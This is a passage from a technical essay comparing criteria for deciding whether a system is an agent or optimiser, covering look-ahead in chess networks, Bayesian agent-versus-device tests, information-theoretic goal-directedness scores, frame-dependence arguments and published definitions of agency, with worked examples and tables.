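In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network compares the two lines. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, but concedes that the methods cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

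Look-ahead inside a network also does not always determine what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the network ranked the correct move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, and the future moves still had a causal effect on the odds of the correct move. But the late layers favoured safe play, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. Editing the activations to weaken this preference let the network solve 71.7% of the puzzles.

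An investigator who found only the look-ahead would predict the wrong move in each of these puzzles. A test for search should therefore check both that the system compares options and that its final action follows from the comparison.

### The circularity problem

Requiring use and search excludes the clocks, the rock and the spring, but adding these requirements to the assumptions of the Internal Model Principle would make a selection theorem of the kind Wentworth wants circular. The theorem would assume a controller that uses a model to compare plans, which is what it was supposed to prove.

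The cart shows how difficult it is to do without such an assumption. Any premise about how the cart moves while its sensor works is true of both the stored rule and the planner, so it cannot imply search. Requiring success with the sensor cut excludes the bare stored rule but not the one with a predictor. We could also require good results for every cost of the form x² + ru², with r as an input. A fixed number then no longer works, but a formula does:

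u = −Px/(r + P), where P = (1 + √(1 + 4r))/2.

A controller with this formula gives the best move for every r without comparing anything. The formula is also short, so a limit on size wouldn't exclude the controller. Whether the controller searches depends on the definition of search. It takes in a problem and returns a solution, as Wentworth's search process does, but it handles only a very narrow range of problems.

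A theorem about search must therefore be about problems that no short formula solves. Sokoban is a plausible candidate because it is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists expect no fast general method for such problems. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* likewise requires a framework that could represent the everyday world, including parts that the system can't observe. The cart, whose whole state is visible, is too simple to refute Wentworth's conjecture.

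Thobani hopes for a new Internal Model Principle that would show when an agent needs a genuine model to perform a task. The agent's use of the model would then be part of the principle's conclusion. The premises can include interventions on the environment, because we can change the surroundings and watch the response without knowing anything about the system's interior. They can't include the edit test, because we have to identify an internal state and its meaning before we can edit it.

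An investigator studying a particular network can look inside it, edit its states and count the result as evidence, because she isn't trying to derive its structure from its behaviour. Bush and colleagues did this, and their argument is not circular. But their finding about one network can't serve as a premise in a proof that every good Sokoban player must plan.

### Planning done beforehand

The stored rule gives a more practical reason not to require search. It brings the cart to the mark from any starting point at the lowest possible cost, so it is an optimiser by the behavioural standards. A search requirement wrongly excludes it just because someone did the algebra in advance. Requiring offline running also excludes it, but the edit test does not.

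Counting the engineer as part of the system doesn't help here, just as counting the programmers didn't help with the chess program. The controller also never did its own planning, unlike the robot that photographed the maze.

A commenter on Wentworth's post described a case in which the right boundary is less obvious. A central computer sends out robots that follow simple fixed policies. Each day it finds the robots that collected the most of some resource and deploys more like them. In a faster version, the computer trains a predictor on the robots' video recordings, then searches for policies predicted to do well. The faster system as a whole clearly contains a model and a search, but no individual robot contains either.

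Whether this matters depends on what we want to predict. If a landslide blocks the road at noon, the robots already out there will probably get stuck, however well the computer planned the night before. The next day's robots may take another route. We need to know what the robots can do to predict the afternoon, and about the computer to predict the month.

In trained networks, stored planning is hard to separate from present planning. Leela's network learned by imitating the results of a search program, so it could have been only a store of past searches. The experiments suggest that it looks ahead in some difficult positions, though nobody claims that it does so in all of them. Similarly, an experienced driver brakes at a red light without weighing the alternatives, but compares routes when she finds the road closed.

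Requiring a system to search before every action is therefore too strict. Whether it can search when its stored answers no longer fit is a better question, but the answer is more useful for predicting how the system will handle new situations than for deciding whether it is an optimiser. The prediction also depends on the system's model being right. If the motor is reversed and the model isn't corrected, the planner drives the cart away from the mark exactly as fast as the stored rule does.

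## Whether a goal explains the behaviour, and for which observer

A goal can help us predict a system even if we know nothing about how it works. Someone who leaves a queen undefended against a chess engine can expect to lose it, whether the engine searches or looks its moves up in a table. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of agency on this fact. When we adopt what he called the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent and predict that it will do what it should do, given the beliefs and desires we attribute to it. On the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

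*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two stances in three cases. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola and not another path, so Newton's laws explain its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without the program's search. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

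By this standard, a system can be an agent without searching or changing its policy. A chess program with the rules for moving pieces built into its code qualifies, although it failed the test of adapting when its actions have different effects. A lookup table that plays like a grandmaster also qualifies, because the goal of winning is much simpler to state than the table's entries.

### Comparing agents with devices

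To make the comparison exact, Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of explanation a probability each. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal. An observer who has recorded a system's inputs and outputs then proceeds as follows:

1. Take a class of input-output rules and give each a weight for how plausible it is in advance. Work out how probable each rule makes the recorded outputs, and let D be the weighted average.
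2. Take a class of goals and weight them in the same way. For each goal, find the best action at every step, and assume that an agent takes it except for occasional mistakes. Let A be the weighted average probability of the recorded outputs, allowing for different rates of mistakes.
3. If "agent" and "device" seemed equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = A / (A + D).

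They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its own last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 10¹⁴ rules even without random variation. An agent had one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The researchers moved the triangle along several paths and computed −ln D and −ln A. A lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

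| Path | Device, −ln D | Agent, −ln A |
|---|---|---|
| In circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Straight on, turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| At random, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The results mostly agree with common sense. The direct path to a balloon makes "agent" more than 900 times as probable as "device". The roundabout path also favours an agent, although it took 66 steps and the shortest route takes 36, because a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to reach that balloon at all. A short rule explains the path that turned at each wall far better than any of the four goals does, even though that path might look like an attempt to avoid walls.

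The agent explanation is better for the path towards two balloons only if the agent may change its goal along the way. With a fixed goal, its figure rises to 92.1, which is worse than the device explanation's. An observer who allowed unlimited changes of goal could explain almost any path, so Orseau and colleagues make changes less probable as time goes on. Neither explanation fits the random path well, since assuming that each move was a fair choice among four would give 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6, which is better than both.

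The method depends heavily on which rules and goals the observer considers. Suppose a ball rolls 20 squares along a corridor and stops at a balloon, with the other three balloons behind it. For the goal of reaching that balloon, every move was the best one. The formula in *Agents and Devices* then gives this goal a probability of 1/21, and since it is one of four equally weighted goals, A is about 1/84. If we treat all 20 steps as the same situation, the device formula gives

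D = 3! × 20! / 23! = 1/1771.

The probability that the ball is an agent is therefore about 95%. The device explanation gets a low probability because "keep going" starts with no more weight than any other response, although most observers would think of it first. If the fourth balloon were also behind the ball, the same movement would almost certainly count as a device's.

One could instead include every possible program among the devices, and halve a program's weight for each extra bit of its length. "Keep going" would then have a large weight. But some of these programs work out an agent's best action and take it, so the goal explanation can be better than the device explanations only by a limited factor, however long the record is. Penalising slow programs weakens this limit, but the goal explanation isn't penalised for the computation the agent's planning needs, so everything may then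 look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting each bit of a goal's description twice. They accept that the final probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

### Goal-directedness in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the comparison with a score for how well a goal predicts a system's choices, relative to guessing at random. Its example is a variant of the mouse example in *Discovering Agents*. There is no ice, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can see where the cheese is before it moves. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

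To predict what a mouse with this goal would do, we need to allow for mice that pursue it imperfectly. For each level of success, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to assume anything beyond the goal. For a single decision, these policies all have the form

π_β(d) = exp(βU(d)) / Σ exp(βU(d′)),

where U(d) is the expected utility of choice d and the sum runs over all the choices d′. If β = 0, every choice is equally likely. As β increases, the policy chooses the best option more and more reliably. If there are n choices, the maximum entropy goal-directedness of the mouse's actual policy is

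max over β of E[log₂ π_β(d) − log₂(1/n)],

where E is the average over what the mouse really does. Suppose it goes to the cheese with probability p. The value of β that predicts it best is the one for which π_β also goes to the cheese with probability p, so the score is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Chance of going to the cheese | Best β | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ∞ | 1 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.531 |
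| 80% | 0.69 | 0.278 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | −∞ | 1 |

The value in the second row equals the information from the one-bit sensor that was wrong 10% of the time, because the formula is the same. In the last row, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, since neither result is likely to be an accident. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* notes that one could make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

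Being predictable isn't enough for a high score. A mouse that always turns right finds the cheese half the time, and its score for reaching the cheese is 0, although we can predict every move. Its score for being on the right is 1 bit. We therefore have to say which goal a score is for.

If the goal is unknown, the method takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. The researchers tested this on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. They made the goal easier by extending the target area from one square to four. The optimal policy's score for the stated goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which makes sense because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36 nats. The policy always went to the nearest part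 of the target area, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the goal it was optimal for.

The measure gives mixed results on systems that a criterion of agency should exclude. The clocks in Aberystwyth and Brighton always agree, and the Aberystwyth clock's next reading can be treated as a choice among twelve. If the utility depends only on the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock scores 0. If the utility is 1 when the clocks agree, only one of the twelve readings achieves it, and the Aberystwyth clock always shows that reading. It then scores log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits per hour, whereas a thermostat that can only turn a heater on or off can score at most 1 bit per decision.

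Like the mutual information between the clocks, this score falls to 0 if someone sets the Brighton clock at random. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions applying the measure under interventions as future work, mainly because a goal that predicts behaviour in some circumstances may fail in others. Judging from the clocks, interventions are needed even to exclude systems that are merely correlated.

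### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. They begin with three variants of the mouse:

- There is no cheese in the grid. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it.
- A stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so its behaviour is as good as any available to it, and it might seem to crave cheese.
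- A black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes, so we can't distinguish a mouse that wants to get there from one that moves at random.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that a system's score is 0 for any utility it cannot affect. If every choice has the same expected utility, π_β is uniform for every β, so the goal predicts the mouse's choices no better than guessing. The mouse in the grid without cheese and the stone therefore both score 0. These cases would be a problem for the measure if goal-directedness meant doing as well as possible.

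Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's choice does affect the path it takes, though each path has the same utility. The definition still gives 0, since it depends only on expected utilities. The score could be positive if the observer also cared how soon the mouse arrived and one way was quicker, but that score would be for a different goal.

They also object that when there is no cheese, no behaviour can score above 0. All behaviours are then equally directed at cheese, so a score of 0 does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is correct. A hungry mouse searching an empty grid scores 0 for cheese although it would eat some if it could. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also warns that a low score may only mean that the chosen variables provide no evidence. The natural remedy is to test the mouse with cheese in the grid.

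It is harder to say what the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, anything yellow, or an end to its hunger. Moving the coin in CoinRun tested whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level, and offering the mouse yellow soap would test whether it wants cheese or anything yellow. But each experiment settles only the distinctions it tests, and one can always draw more.

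Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they attribute to the many ways networks can implement the same goal. The result shows that raw weights are hard to read, but it doesn't rule out identifying a network's goal by other means. Running the networks on examples from both tasks would probably reveal which task each had learned. In the Sokoban experiments, researchers found plans by studying a network's activity instead of its weights.

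Other agents make the measurement harder. If a second mouse sees the first walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The second mouse's best choice depends on the first's policy, which may in turn depend on the second's. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation quickly becomes intractable and suggest studying goal-directed behaviour in simulations of many agents.

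Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures the fit between a system and the framework someone used to describe it, not a property of the system alone. Their argument supports this, but not the suggestion in "no objective measure exists" that observers can reasonably reach any answer. Observers who fix the same choices, circumstances and utility will all calculate 0.531 bits for the mouse that finds the cheese 90% of the time. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves allow that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures only in suitable settings.

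### Agency and reference frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a broader argument that covers every criterion of agency. They start from a definition with four conditions. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt what it does to those goals. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a prior choice:

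1. Individuality depends on where we draw the boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
2. The source of an action depends on which causal variables we consider. A wall that collapses may seem to be doing something, until we include the wrecking ball that hit it.
3. Having a goal depends on a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees perfectly.
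4. Adaptivity depends on which changes count. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, so it adapts if any change of output counts. It always responds in the same way to the same input, so it doesn't adapt if we require the policy itself to change.

A set of these four choices is called a reference frame. Agency requires all four conditions, so a judgement about agency also depends on the frame.

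The premises differ in strength. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the first premise might only concern which system we are discussing. If a blind person with a cane can detect a kerb and the same person without it can't, these are two systems with different abilities, and there is no disagreement about either. The second is a problem for the procedure in *Discovering Agents*, because its results depend on the variables in the model. The third has a mathematical basis, since a utility function that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour. An observer therefore needs another principle, such as a preference for simple goals or a requirement that the goal improve predictions. The fourth is the difficulty we met with language models with frozen weights and with Nussbaum's controller, where the verdict depended on what we called the policy.

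The argument shows that we have to make these choices, but Abel and colleagues also call them arbitrary. One objection is that agency then depends on perspective, so a rock could become an agent when somebody looks at it differently. This objection is natural for anyone who looks for agency in a system's own workings, as Kagan and colleagues do when they classify systems by how their response rules change.

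A verdict can be relative to a frame even though some frames are better than others. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track. Both statements are true, but someone who wants to know whether the train will reach the next town by noon needs the second. Frames for agency also differ in what they let us predict. We cannot use a causal model that leaves out the wrecking ball to predict that the wall will stay up if the crane driver goes home. Attributing a goal to the broken thermostat lets us predict only what we could already predict from knowing that its output is stuck. If a working thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, we can predict what the heater will do when someone opens a window, lights a fire or adds insulation.

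Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle. This principle will not settle every case. The thermostat's rule and its goal are about equally useful descriptions, so there may be no fact about which is better. The best boundary can also depend on the question, as it did for the robots that a central computer sends out each day. But it is hard to think of a question we could answer better by treating a rock as an agent.

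### Beliefs for every regulator

The intentional stance attributes beliefs as well as goals, and two results from 2025 show how easy it is to do so. The first is the theorem by which Virgo and colleagues attributed beliefs to every good regulator, even a doorstop. Write a joint state as (e, w), where e is the environment's state and w the regulator's, and let X⁺ be a non-empty invariant subset of the good set K. The belief in state w is then

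B(w) = the set of all e for which (e, w) is in X⁺.

For the interpretation to be consistent, the beliefs must change in the way that a reasonable person's would:

1. Start with the environment states in B(w).
2. Work out where each of them would lead, given the regulator's action.
3. Discard those that contradict the regulator's new sensor reading.
4. Check that everything left is in B(w′), where w′ is the regulator's next state.

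B(w′) may contain more states than step 3 leaves, because the regulator may forget something it has learned.

To prove this, suppose X⁺ is invariant. Each state (e, w) in X⁺ then leads to some (e′, w′) that is also in X⁺, so e′ is in B(w′) by definition, as step 4 requires. The same reasoning works in reverse. The good set K provides the goals. In state w, the regulator "wants" the environment to be in one of the states e for which (e, w) is in K. Since X⁺ lies within K, every environment state the regulator considers possible is also one it "wants".

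A thermostat makes a simple example. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when it reads 21 degrees, turns it on when it reads 19, and otherwise leaves it alone. All temperatures from 19 to 21 are good. The system then cycles through four joint states:

(19, on) → (20, on) → (21, off) → (20, off) → (19, on).

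The thermostat believes that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees while the heater is on, so B(on) is {19, 20}, and at 20 or 21 while it is off, so B(off) is {20, 21}. After a step of heating, the room must be at 20 or 21. If the thermostat now reads 21, it turns the heater off. Its new belief, "20 or 21", is correct but less exact than the reading, which rules out 20.

This thermostat doesn't satisfy feedback structure, because its next state depends on more than its present one. When the heater is on, it keeps heating if the room was at 19 degrees and stops if the room was at 20. The Internal Model Principle therefore doesn't apply to it, but the theorem of Virgo and colleagues does.

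Baltieri and colleagues worked out what kind of beliefs the Internal Model Principle allows. They start with a controller that models another system in the principle's sense, so each controller state corresponds to a set of one or more states of that system. An observer can treat this set as the controller's belief and interpret the controller as performing Bayesian filtering, which tracks a changing situation by combining predictions with new observations. The version they use tracks only which states are possible, not how probable each one is.

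But these beliefs are unusual. Because of feedback structure, the controller's new belief does not depend on what it observes, and different beliefs never overlap, because each state of the modelled system belongs to exactly one controller state. The Aberystwyth clock, a typical case, "believes" at three o'clock that the Brighton clock shows 3, and an hour later "believes" that it shows 4 without having observed it. The thermostat's beliefs do depend on its readings, and they overlap at 20 degrees. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the principle's notion of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view.

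However, being able to attribute beliefs to a system is far too permissive a criterion of agency. If the observer counts all states as good, the theorem applies even to the rock on the beach, without any coarse-graining. We can also swap the thermostat and the room. The room then "believes" that the heater is off at 21 degrees, and that it may be on or off at 20.

The attributed beliefs also need not help anyone predict anything. To work out B(w), the observer has to know which joint states belong to X⁺, and so must already understand how the regulator and its environment behave together. Dennett valued the intentional stance because it lets us predict a system without this knowledge. For example, a chess player can anticipate an engine's reply without knowing anything about its program. But to discover the doorstop's single unchanging belief, an observer must first work out when the door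 stays open.

Virgo and colleagues hold that the observer chooses the interpretation, but that the choice is not arbitrary because the patterns that make it possible exist in the system. To reduce the observer's role, they suggest studying every possible boundary and goal together, scoring interpretations numerically, or prioritising goals with a biological basis, such as an organism's survival. They do not propose interpretability as a test of agency.

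We can score an interpretation by whether it predicts what a system does when the beliefs it ascribes are false. If someone puts ice on the thermostat's sensor in a warm room, the belief interpretation predicts that the thermostat will take the room to be cold and heat it further, which it does. If someone moves the hands of the Brighton clock, the belief ascribed to the Aberystwyth clock also becomes false, but the Aberystwyth clock's behaviour doesn't change.

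## Choosing and combining the criteria

All the criteria so far make mistakes, but about different systems. The table below applies eight of them to nine systems:

- Theorem: the system meets the two conditions of the Internal Model Principle.
- Influence: the system and its environment affect each other.
- Recovery: the system returns to a target after a disturbance.
- Adaptation: the system changes its policy if its actions have different effects.
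- Many goals: the system has low regret over a wide range of goals.
- Model use: the system passes the edit test, so changing its internal model changes its actions to match.
- Search: the system compares possible actions before it takes one.
- Goal: a goal predicts the system's behaviour better than a mechanical rule does.

The first four systems are not agents on most accounts. The other five bring about a narrow range of outcomes from many starting points, so we can count them as optimisers. The most debatable of the five is the lookup table, which lists what a competent agent would do for every goal and every possible history. "Depends" means the verdict changes with how we describe the system, its target or the change we make to it.

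| System | Theorem | Influence | Recovery | Adaptation | Many goals | Model use | Search | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clocks | Wrong pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends |
| Rock on the beach | Wrong pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Ball in a bowl | Wrong pass | Wrong pass | Wrong pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends |
| Bicycle spring | Wrong pass | Wrong pass | Wrong pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends |
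| Integral controller | Pass | Pass | Pass | Wrong fail | Wrong fail | Pass | Wrong fail | Depends |
| Adaptive controller | Depends | Pass | Pass | Depends | Wrong fail | Pass | Wrong fail | Depends |
| Lookup table | Wrong fail | Pass | Pass | Depends | Pass | Pass | Wrong fail | Pass |
| Frozen Sokoban network | Wrong fail | Pass | Depends | Wrong fail | Wrong fail | Pass | Depends | Pass |
| Language-model agent | Wrong fail | Pass | Depends | Depends | Depends | Pass | Depends | Pass |

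The theorem's conditions misclassify seven of the nine systems. They admit all four non-agents, including the ball, which passes because only one joint state counts as good and there is nothing to compare it with. They exclude the lookup table and both networks because these keep responding to new observations while succeeding, which violates feedback structure.

Influence and recovery wrongly admit the ball and the spring. Both push on their surroundings, and after a knock, friction brings each to rest in the same place as before. Adaptation is too strict because it excludes the integral controller, which fails if someone reverses its actuator, and the Sokoban network, whose weights never change. Requiring a system to do well at many goals is also too strict, because it excludes anything that is good at only one. Search excludes the two controllers and the lookup table because somebody else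 did their planning in advance.

The last criterion makes no errors in the table, but mainly because it gives no definite verdict on five of the nine systems. Model use does better, classifying all nine correctly. But it isn't sufficient for agency, because a photocopier passes the test. The image in the copier's memory matches the page on the glass, and if we edit the image, the copier prints what it would have printed from a different page.

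### What each kind of error costs

A criterion can serve as the premise of a theorem, as an empirical test or as a definition, and the two kinds of error matter differently in each role.

Someone looking for a selection theorem should start with a premise that is too strict and try to relax it, because wrongly admitting one system makes the theorem false, while wrongly excluding an optimiser only narrows its scope. For example, the claim that every system that recovers from disturbances contains a world model is false, because the ball recovers and has no world model. If the premise is instead low regret on many goals, the theorem doesn't apply to the Sokoban network, but it is still true of the systems it does apply to.

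Wentworth's conjecture is slightly weaker, because Wentworth claims only that a world model and a search process are very probable. A single counterexample wouldn't refute it, but a common type would.

The opposite is true of a condition meant only to be necessary for agency, such as the changing rules of response that Kagan and colleagues require. A single agent that fails such a condition is enough to refute it, but non-agents can meet it without counting against it.

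Both errors count against a definition. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde describe a tension between matching the ordinary meaning of "agent" and being precise, and warn that strict definitions easily become too narrow or too broad. They offer their own definition as a proposal that later experiments may force them to revise. They also point out that many earlier definitions rely on undefined terms. If an agent is "a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals", we still need to know when a system is trying and what its goals are. Such a definition rarely gives a wrong answer about the ball, but only because each reader can decide what counts as trying.

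For an empirical test, the right balance between false alarms and missed agents depends on how much harm each error does. A company deciding which of its programs to monitor may prefer many false alarms to one missed agent. A biologist who wants a sample of only agents would rather miss some than include a non-agent.

### A numerical example

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the systems we want to classify are agents, and that a test passes 90% of agents and 20% of everything else. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are agents and 900 are not. The test passes 90 of the agents and 180 of the others, so a system that passes has only a 90/270 = 1/3 chance of being an agent. Most of the systems that pass are not agents, even though the test is fairly accurate, because non-agents are so much more common.

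Now suppose we have a second test that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| Rule for counting a system as an agent | Agents admitted (of 100) | Others admitted (of 900) | Chance that an admitted system is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the first test | 90 | 180 | 0.33 |
| Passes both tests | 81 | 36 | 0.69 |
| Passes at least one test | 99 | 324 | 0.23 |

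Requiring both passes doubles the chance that an admitted system is an agent, but it misses 19% of the agents instead of 10%. If a missed agent is c times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error totals are 10c + 180 for a single test, 19c + 36 for requiring both passes, and c + 324 for accepting either pass. All three are equal when c = 16. Requiring both passes gives the lowest total when c is smaller than 16, and accepting either pass does when c is larger.

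The number 16 is the ratio of non-agents to agents (288 to 18) among the systems that pass one test and fail the other. Choosing between the two rules means choosing how to treat these systems.

All this assumes that the two tests are independent within each group, so that passing one doesn't make an agent, or a non-agent, more likely to pass the other. If the second test only repeats the first, the same 90 agents and 180 non-agents pass both, and the chance that a system passing both is an agent stays at 1/3. Partial overlap gives a result in between. For example, if the second test repeats the first result half the time and is independent otherwise, about 86 agents and 108 non-agents pass both, and the chance is 0.44.

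Repeating the same test can still help if its errors come from luck. Kagan and colleagues give the example of the best player at a poker table, who may lose because of bad cards. Watching her play another hundred hands would help because she would get different cards. But the ball rolls back to the bottom for the same reason every time, so knocking it another hundred times would not help.

### Criteria that repeat each other

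Of the four non-agents in the table of systems, influence and recovery both exclude the clocks and the rock and admit the ball and the spring. Testing for influence after testing for recovery therefore adds almost nothing, at least with non-agents like these.

Two tests also overlap when a theorem proves that every system passing the first must pass the second, as any selection theorem does. Running the second test after the first then gives no further reason to call the system an agent. For example, we needn't look for a one-to-one match between controller and environment once we know that feedback structure and detectability hold. Likewise, if a system has passed the test on many goals, extracting a world model from its policy by the method of Richens and colleagues is a useful check on their theorem's assumptions, but not further evidence of agency.

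How much adaptation and competence overlap depends on what we vary in the tests. If a system has low regret across a range of environments, including some where its actions have reversed effects, it has already shown that it can cope with the reversal. If we vary only the goals, low regret doesn't show this, so testing for adaptation is worthwhile.

Two different tests can also fail together because they depend on the same choice, such as where to draw the boundary between a system and its environment. If we count a robot's battery and motors as part of its environment, we may get misleading results for influence, recovery and adaptation all at once. Repeating the tests with a different boundary is therefore useful, even if the first results agreed.

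The errors of the recovery and model-use criteria are more independent. The ball and the spring recover but fail the edit test, while the photocopier passes the edit test but doesn't bring anything back to a target. Requiring both criteria excludes all five non-agents and admits the integral controller, the adaptive controller and the lookup table. The verdict on the two networks depends on which target we test. This pair suits an investigator who can look inside the system and is willing to count a good thermostat as a minimal agent. However, using the pair as a premise would make a theorem about world models circular.

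### Requiring every condition

Most published definitions combine several conditions and require all of them. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose paper appeared in 2009, have three:

1. Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do it.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system repeatedly changes the terms on which it interacts with its environment, which the environment typically doesn't do in return.
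3. Normativity: the system makes these changes according to norms that come from its own organisation.

The asymmetry condition requires more than system and environment affecting each other. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, mostly under gravity. But the diver meets the condition because their muscles changed the situation from standing to falling. The bicycle spring fails it because the spring constantly exchanges forces with the ground without ever changing how the two interact.

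Barandiaran and colleagues test their three conditions on five cases. A gas in a container fails all three. When sugar enters a cell by passive osmosis, the cell fails only asymmetry, because it does nothing to bring the sugar in. A kitten being warmed by its mother also fails asymmetry, because the mother is the one acting. Parkinson's tremors come from the person but follow no norm, so they fail only normativity. A bacterium swimming towards food to keep its metabolism going passes all three.

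These cases show that asymmetry and normativity each exclude something that the other admits. They don't show this for individuality, because the only case that fails it also fails the other two. Barandiaran and colleagues call individuality a precondition for the other two criteria, so any system that passes those must also pass individuality, and testing for it separately excludes nothing more.

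It has a different purpose, which is to remove the observer's choice of boundary. If an agent needed an observer to say where it ended, that observer would be an agent who needed another observer, and so on forever. To avoid this, the full definition requires a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The agent's boundary is the boundary of this network. This partly answers Abel and colleagues, who built their four conditions on this definition by splitting normativity into having goals and adapting to them. However, Barandiaran and colleagues allow the network to consist of chemical reactions, brain activity or social habits, which can overlap in the same animal, so an observer still has to decide which network to study.

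The definition is far too narrow as a test for optimisers. All nine systems in the table fail it because none of them maintains itself. That is the correct result for the clocks, the rock, the ball and the spring, but not for the other five. The definition may also admit some non-agents, such as a candle flame. The flame's heat vaporises wax, the burning vapour produces the heat, and the rising air draws in the oxygen that the flame needs. It is unclear whether this counts as changing the terms of an interaction, and Barandiaran and colleagues concede that their account of such changes is incomplete.

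*Transforming Agency* (2024) applies the same three conditions to large language models. A model fails individuality because people keep it running, and because it's unclear whether "the system" is the text being processed, the trained network or the hardware. It fails normativity because its training objective comes from outside and nothing it does puts its own existence at risk. It partly meets the condition on asymmetry, since each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Adding memory, planning and tools makes the model more of a source of its own activity, but it still fails the other two conditions. On this definition, no amount of skill at completing tasks would make a language model an agent. The definition might suit someone asking whether anything matters to the system, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the system will work around an obstacle.

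More recently, Bent (2025) proposed three minimum requirements for AI agents in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. The system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through several planned steps and adapt those goals to circumstances. It must also keep a representation of its environment between interactions. Simple chatbots, classifiers and all systems without memory fail these requirements. Language models with tools may pass, depending on how developers build them.

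The memory requirement wrongly excludes the controller that multiplies the cart's position by −0.618. It needs no memory because each reading contains everything relevant to the next move. The ban on fixed targets wrongly excludes chess engines, whose goal is always to win. Bent applies these requirements inconsistently, counting an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent although its single objective, to clean, is just as fixed. Bent also excludes older expert systems partly because they cannot learn, but learning isn't one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner can't learn either.

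Each added condition makes it more likely that some agents will be wrongly excluded. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires five elements: perception, intent, a judgement of what matters in the situation, constraints on what the system may do, and feedback. If each were an independent test that 90% of agents passed, only about 59% (0.9⁵) would pass all five. Ferreira reduces this problem by accepting elements that are only partly present. The requirement for constraints is still odd because, taken literally, it excludes any system that recognises no limits on its behaviour, however effectively it pursues its aims.

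### Degrees on several dimensions

A rule that requires a system to pass both tests discards information, because it treats systems that pass one test the same as systems that pass neither. In the numerical example, the odds that a system is an agent are 9 to 4 if it passes both tests, 1 to 16 if it passes one and 1 to 576 if it passes neither.

One way to keep this information is to grade systems instead of passing or failing them. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, start from Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent and divide it into three abilities, each with three levels:

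- Generating actions: from the present observation only (reactive), from a summary of the situation (stateful), or from flexible knowledge and beliefs (epistemic).
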